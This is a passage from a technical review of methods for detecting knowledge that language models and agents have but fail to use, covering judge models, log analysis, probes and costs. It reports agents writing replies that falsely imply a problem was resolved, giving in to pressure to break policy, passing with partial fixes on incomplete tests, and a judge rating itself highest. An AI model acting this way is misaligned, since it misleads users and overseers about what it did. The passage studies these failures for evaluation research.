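(The paired difference covers the 251 faulty runs whose originals were in the test set, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two columns before it.)

Four types of mistake left the reply unchanged. The judge that saw only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the mistakes of each type, but it could not have detected any of them, because its input was identical to the clean run's. When the same model read the whole log and checked each step, it flagged all 200 of these mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter judge had the highest detection rate in the table, but it was useless because it flagged almost everything.

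Both the input and the instructions affected the result. In a later set of runs, the 14-billion-parameter model received every step but was instructed to judge only the reply. Its paired difference on mistakes that left the reply unchanged was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when it was instructed to check each step.

The judge read the whole log but did not reliably check the reply against it. One type of mistake added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of the four wordings of this mistake every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. Taking a majority of three judgments did not help, because the judge mostly missed the same cases each time.

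Real mistakes were also harder to catch than inserted ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests itself, and the automatic checks found 13 faulty runs. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order, stopped and wrote a reply that read as if the problem had been resolved. These runs are close to the failure this section covers, in which an agent has the information and does nothing with it.

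A rule that looks sensible can do worse on real runs than on scripted ones. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required agents to call tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 inserted cases of a wrong tool with no false alarms on the scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that the other checks had passed.

An evaluator can use the same pairing to check reports of ignored information. For each log where a judge reports that the agent ignored a fact, the evaluator deletes that fact from a copy of the log and asks the judge again. If the judge still reports ignored information, it is not responding to the fact.

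### Scoring each step

Some benchmarks label every step of a run, much like the step graders for written reasoning. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models on four sets of tasks. Two experts labelled each step +1 if it was correct and made progress, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. They agreed on 89.1% of steps. After a mistake, later steps that depend on it also count as −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

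Many steps in failed runs were correct, from 25.5% on questions that combine several Wikipedia articles to 64.3% on a test of tool calls. But a high share of correct steps does not always mean a model is better. The weakest of the five models had a fairly high share because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

The researchers then asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and found the first mistake, or correctly reported none, in 65.8% of runs. Labeling every step correct would match roughly 58% of the human labels, calculated from the published shares and averaged over the four sets, and six of the 20 models had a lower average than that. The two models that the researchers examined in detail labeled steps correct too often and did worst on neutral steps. That is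 a problem for detecting ignored information, because the value of a search result may become clear only several steps later.

The −1 label also covers invented evidence, broken rules and misread tool results, so someone looking for ignored information would need to ask about it separately.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, do ask about it. Their benchmark has 320 tasks, and a language model scores each turn from 0 to 1 for goal alignment (*g*), efficiency (*e*), use of available information (*i*) and checking of results (*v*):

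turn score = *g* × (0.4*e* + 0.4*i* + 0.2*v*)

The process score for a run is the average over its turns. Across the runs, it had a correlation of 0.466 with task success. Squaring that gives about 0.22, so the process score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in outcomes, which is too little for either measure to replace the other.

The process score is an average over turns, so it is poor at detecting a single ignored fact. In a run of 30 turns, one turn scoring 0 instead of 1 for using information lowers the process score by at most 0.4/30, or about 0.013. The evaluator should look at the scores for individual turns, which can locate faults that the average obscures. Wu and colleagues describe a failed run in which the early turns scored well for aims and use of information but poorly for checking, and the agent finally delivered a result it had not verified.

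Scores from the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, correlated closely with human scores (0.912). Four judge models had an average correlation of 0.81 with one another. Judges' scores can correlate highly even when one judge is consistently stricter than another, which matters when a run needs a fixed minimum score to pass. Opus 4.8 was also among the models tested, and it gave itself the highest process score on the text tasks.

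### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can't interpret an agent's score without reading the agent's log. They support this with a study of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer while following a written policy. The researchers looked first at tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Judge models read the logs alongside the official answers, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including database errors and official answers that contradicted the policy.

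The measure was the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. Across 13 models, it averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones, which implies an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Many of the original failures are therefore not evidence that the agent lacked knowledge or failed to use it, because it had little chance of passing.

In the logs, agents also disregarded information they had. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, although both had access to the policy.

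Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut or misunderstanding, especially as tasks get longer. Their own case supports this, since they found the faulty tasks through the logs.

Another objection is that only outcomes matter in the real world, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. The researchers answer that a benchmark is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a successful agent may fail if the tools or environment change slightly. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a user who needs one task done. It is much less persuasive for an evaluator trying to explain a low score, because an agent that never found a file can end with the same result as one that found it and ignored it.

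Kirgis and colleagues also respond to the worry that unreliable judges just replace one reliability problem with another. They say that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. That is plausible, but Mohammadi's judge missed nearly all of three invented promises, so it isn't always easy enough. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a judge against human labels on logs that weren't used to write its instructions, and comparing how often a behaviour occurs in failed and successful runs. If agents ignore a certain document equally often in both, ignoring it probably doesn't cause the failures.

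### Right results reached by luck

Evaluators can also use logs to find cases where an agent gets the right result without a sound process. This kind of luck raises the score above what the agent's knowledge would justify. An evaluator who adjusts scores upward for unused information but not downward for luck will overestimate the agent.

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for lucky results in 1,136 successful runs on 47 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. For each task, they merged several other successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They then scored each run on how well it matched the map and how sensibly it moved between exploring, editing and testing, using fixed rules rather than a judge model. They classed 122 runs (10.7%) as lucky. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

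The most common pattern, with 42 runs, was trial and error until something worked. In another 41, the agent made only a partial fix, which passed because the tests were incomplete. But the researchers describe 15 of the 122 as valid solutions by an unusual route. Without those, the share falls to 9.4%.

By the same scores, 54.9% of the 679 failed runs stayed fairly close to a known route. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that these agents had a reasonable strategy but made a local error, which makes their logs a good place to look for information that the agent found but did not use. The score can't confirm this, because an agent can open all the right files and still not understand the bug.

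## What each method costs and the order in which to run them

Regrading stored replies can take just an afternoon, while a steering experiment needs the model's weights, a working probe and several control runs. The table compares what each method requires and what it can establish. A "pass" is one run of the model over a text. The skilled times are rough estimates for someone who knows the method and already has the benchmark running.

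| Method | Access | Labels | Computing | Skilled time | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading replies | Text | Answer key | Almost none | Hours | The grader missed right answers |
| Logit margin and threshold | Output probabilities | Answer key | One pass per question | Hours | The output ranks the answers well, but a bias hides it |
| Worked examples or reasoning | Text | Answer key | One longer reply per question | Hours to a day | The model can give the answer under other conditions |
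| Repeated sampling | Text | Answer key | Up to 1,000 replies per question | A day or two | The model sometimes gives the answer |
| Scoring written reasoning | Full reasoning text | Answer key, hand-labelled sample | One or more judge readings per trace | Days | The model reached the answer and dropped it |
| Scoring agent logs | Logs | List of required evidence, hand-labelled sample | One or more judge readings per log | Days | The agent received the information and did not act on it |
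| Probe | Weights | Hundreds to thousands of examples | One pass per example | Days | The answer is decodable |
| Steering or erasure | Weights | As for the probe | Several runs per question | A week or more | Changing the information changes the output |
| Jacobian lens | Weights | Answer key, for scoring only | Large one-off calculation | A week or more | A hypothesis about what the model represents |
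| Trained describer | Weights | None for the final training | Training two copies of the model | Weeks | The same, in sentences |

Methods that take more work do not always give stronger evidence. If a model answers correctly after seeing four worked examples, that is better evidence of usable knowledge than a probe's result, and the test takes far less work.

### A budget for 1,700 questions

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tested each model on about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each, or about 1.7 million per model. They describe the amount of computation this required as a key limitation, and it is why they used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

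Grading can take more compute than sampling, because the answers are only a few words long and the judge writes out its steps before each verdict. Suppose an answer takes 5 tokens, and the judge reads 400 tokens and writes 100 to grade it. For 1.7 million answers, the model generates 8.5 million tokens, while a judge that grades every answer separately generates 170 million.

Gekhman and colleagues ran the judge only on answers that did not exactly match the reference. This saves little grading when most answers are wrong. On the spouse questions, only 669 of about 315,000 answers matched exactly. Grading each distinct answer once saves much more. With 250 distinct answers per question, roughly the number for the spouse questions, the judge gives 425,000 verdicts instead of 1.7 million.

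*Insights Generator* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 at five times those prices. At these rates, 425,000 verdicts would cost about $380 with Haiku or $1,900 with Opus.

The table compares this design with a probe that scores one answer per question.

| | 1,000 samples per question | Probe on one answer per question |
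|---|---|---|
| Answers to generate | 1,700,000 | 1,700 |
| Answers to grade | 425,000 | 1,700 |
| Passes to score the answers | 850,000 | 1,700 |
| Labelled training examples | None | 2,000–4,000 |
| Storage for hidden states | None | 0.34 GB, plus 0.4–0.8 GB for training |

The 850,000 passes consist of two for each distinct answer, one for the answer probability and one for P(True). The probe can reuse the first pass, so adding a probe to a finished sampling study takes very little extra computation. Probing one answer per question takes much less computation than the full study, but it can show only whether that answer looks right, not whether the right answer outranks the plausible wrong ones, as the measure K requires.

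Fewer than 1,000 samples may be enough. For Mistral's answers about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability covered. However, an answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and almost no chance of being absent from 1,000. An evaluator could therefore draw 100 samples for every question and continue only where the right answer has not appeared.

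Producing the probe's training examples can also take a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues used only training questions that the model answered correctly. If those questions were as hard as the test questions, where greedy answers were right 21% of the time, finding 2,000 of them would take over 9,000 attempts. They then drew 200 more answers to each question, at least 400,000 in total, and kept one wrong answer per question. Stopping at the first wrong answer would avoid most of that work. They found that the probe performed almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000.

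### Saving hidden states and running probes

In a model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per hidden state, such as Qwen2.5 7B, saving one token at every layer in 16-bit precision takes

3,584 × 28 × 2 bytes = 200,704 bytes

or about 341 MB for 1,700 questions. Saving every token of a long text takes far more. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), which studies agents that search for information, a failed run averages 65,100 tokens. All 28 layers would take 13 GB for one such run and 22 TB for 1,700 of them. A single layer would still take about 0.8 TB.

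In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They recommend saving hidden states to disk for probes that read one layer, so that researchers can try many probe designs without rerunning the model. Saving is less attractive for probes that read many layers. Training on long inputs increased costs more than tenfold, but probes trained only on short inputs did worse on long ones, so an evaluator can't assume that a probe trained on short questions will work on agent logs.

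Fitting the probe takes little computing. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) built probes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using 2,000 labelled comments, with 1,400 for training and the rest for validation and testing. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop, almost all of it spent collecting the hidden states. A model with 7 billion parameters is more than 50 times the size of this version of GPT-2 and would normally need a graphics processor, but the number of passes through the model would be the same.

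Checking that the software saves the right numbers can take longer. In vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, layers of Llama-type models return the hidden state in two parts. Code that saves only the first part records the output of one component instead of the full hidden state. Khatri's software adds the two parts and checks the result against a slower, standard library. Saving hidden states can also slow the model down. In tests of *ProbeX*, an open-source tool, there was almost no slowdown with one method on a graphics processor, but each token took nearly three times as long when vLLM's usual optimisations were off.

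Companies that run probes on live traffic report very low costs. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes made fewer errors than a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that probes need about a millionth of the computing that medium-sized language models need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion, at two operations per parameter.

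These figures cover only running a trained probe on a model that is already processing the text. They exclude labeling the data, training the probe and running the controls, which make up most of an evaluator's costs.

The evaluator can borrow another idea from production. Kramár and colleagues used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about one fiftieth as much. Similarly, a script could grade the replies it can parse and pass only the rest to a judge.

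### Building a lens or a describer

Calculating an exact Jacobian lens takes a lot of computation. Each backward pass measures how the hidden states at every layer affect one of the 3,584 numbers in the final hidden state. Repeating this for every number, over the 1,000 passages that Gurnee and colleagues used, takes about 3.6 million backward passes, though approximations could reduce the total. The finished lens takes up only about 0.7 GB and works for any later question about the same model, so it is worth checking whether someone has already published one.

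A describer takes more compute and memory because it requires training two copies of the model. A common training method uses 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so each copy of a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 GB before it processes any text. That is hard to justify for one benchmark unless nobody can say what knowledge to look for.

### Running agents and reading their logs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The average cost of testing one agent on a whole benchmark ranged from $13 to $452, depending on the benchmark. The researchers ran most tests only once because of the expense, so they could not estimate how much the scores would vary by chance.

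The next table estimates the cost of reading 1,700 logs of 65,100 tokens each. The model prices cover reading each log once and exclude the model's output. The human times come from two published datasets that *MAADBench* (2026) compares. To convert these times to costs, the table uses the paper's assumed wage of $20 an hour, which is low for skilled work.

| Reader | Cost per log | Cost of 1,700 logs |
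|---|---|---|
| Script with fixed rules | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.07 | $111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.33 | $553 |
| One person, 27.5 minutes | $9.17 | $15,600 |
| One person and four checkers, 115 minutes in total | $38 | $65,200 |

Scripts should therefore come first. *Transect* (2026), a package for analysing logs, separates scanners that extract information without calling a model from those that need a judge model. But fixed rules miss some cases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) investigated unexpectedly low scores on a hacking test and found clear refusals that contained no obvious keywords.

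People can then check what a model finds. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each complete failed run. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 read 2,184 logs and checked at least 30 flagged runs by hand for one question on each of three benchmarks. Reading 30 logs at 27.5 minutes each takes about 14 hours. If 27 of the 30 flags are correct, the estimated share of correct flags is 90%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Checking only flagged runs cannot show how many cases the model missed, so the evaluator should also read some unflagged runs.

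Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that log analysis takes time and money, but argue that it costs less than running more tests. The leaderboard's figures support this. Its runs used about 115,000 tokens each on average, so reading one run's log at GPT-5's price of $1.25 per million input tokens would cost about $0.14. Reading it five times to refine the judge's instructions would cost less than half as much as the run.

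Reading a few logs before running the whole benchmark can save more. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results that had cost about $1,000 for one customer-service agent, because log analysis showed that the worked examples in its prompt came from the test set.

### What outsiders can test on closed models

Anyone who can send prompts to a commercial model can regrade its replies, change the prompt, add worked examples, draw repeated samples and ask it to judge a proposed answer. A user who runs the model as an agent can also read the log of its commands and their results, and plant information in its environment. Some services provide probabilities for the most likely tokens, which may be enough to calculate the margin between two answer words if both are listed.

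Probes, lenses and steering require the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. Scoring written reasoning requires the full text, so it cannot be done on a service that shows only a summary. An evaluator without this access can still show that a model has unused knowledge by finding a prompt that elicits the right answer. If every prompt fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the information or holds it in a form that prompts do not elicit.

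A developer could run the evaluator's test without releasing the weights. The evaluator would supply the questions, the labels and a fixed analysis plan, and the developer would return the scores or the saved hidden states. The data for 1,700 questions would take up 341 MB, which is easy to send. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer used the right model and layer, unless an independent party supervised the run.

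Closed services can also change during a study. Kapoor and colleagues report that one provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Another service could, by default, send successive requests to copies of a model stored at different precisions. If an evaluator tests the original prompt one week and the improved prompt the next, a change in the model could look like recovered knowledge. Alternating the two prompts within one session reduces this risk.

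### The order of checks

Before starting, the evaluator should hold out some whole topics or question templates from all fitting and prompt selection. The evaluator then runs the checks roughly in order of the resources they need, from least to most.

1. Read about 50 wrong replies, or about ten complete logs for an agent. Look for format errors, cut-off text, refusals and technical faults. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent that hits a usage limit can fail silently and receive a score of zero. Fix these problems and regrade everything. If few errors remain, stop.
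2. If the questions have fixed answers and the probabilities are available, check how much probability the allowed answers receive and calculate the AUROC of the margin. If it is high, fit a threshold. Stop if the threshold corrects most of the errors on the questions set aside. An AUROC far below 0.5 calls for different answer labels.
3. Change the wording, add worked examples in several orders and allow reasoning. If the model now answers correctly, the low score did not reflect what it can do. It may have worked the answer out afresh, but that distinction rarely matters for an estimate of its abilities.
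4. For open questions that are still wrong, draw 100 samples and ask the model to judge the right answer alongside plausible wrong ones. Stop if the right answer appears more often than guessing would explain. If the model only recognises it, report recognition.
5. Search the written reasoning for right answers that the model derived and then dropped. For an agent, do this straight after the first check, looking for required evidence that it received and ignored.
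6. Train a probe, along with a text-only classifier and a classifier on the output probabilities. If the probe does no better than these, stop.
7. If the probe does better, steer towards its answer and towards another plausible answer, and count both the errors corrected and the right answers spoiled.

A lens belongs in this sequence only when the evaluator does not know what information to look for. Its readings can suggest what to test with the other methods.

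A probe is worth running when the earlier checks leave many errors unexplained, the result could change a decision, and the test set is large enough. Suppose that either the probe or the output, but not both, is right on 10% of questions. The difference in their accuracy then has a margin of error of about 1.5 points with 1,700 questions and 4.4 points with 200, so a 3-point gap would be detectable only with the larger set.

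For a dangerous skill, fine-tuning a copy of the model is often a better use of the same labelled examples than training a probe. Fine-tuning shows what the model can do after a little training, which matters more for safety than whether a probe can detect the answer. However, success would not prove that the model already had the knowledge.

If the evaluator finds no unused knowledge with any of these methods, they can report this result, but it does not prove that the model has none.

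### What a report of a gap should contain

A reader needs the following information to judge a reported gap:

- Scores for the internal method and the output on the same questions and with the same metric, and how often each was right when the other was wrong.
- The best result from the output probabilities, including the AUROC of the margin and the accuracy with a fitted threshold. If the service hides the probabilities, the report should give the number of samples and the prompts tried.
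- The score of a surface baseline trained on the same examples as the probe, and how well the source of each question predicts its label.
- The topics, templates or sources that the evaluator held out, and how the evaluator chose the layer, the threshold and the prompt without using them.
- The result of a test of use, with its control and the number of right answers it spoiled. Without such a test, the report should describe the information as decodable and make no claim that the model uses it.
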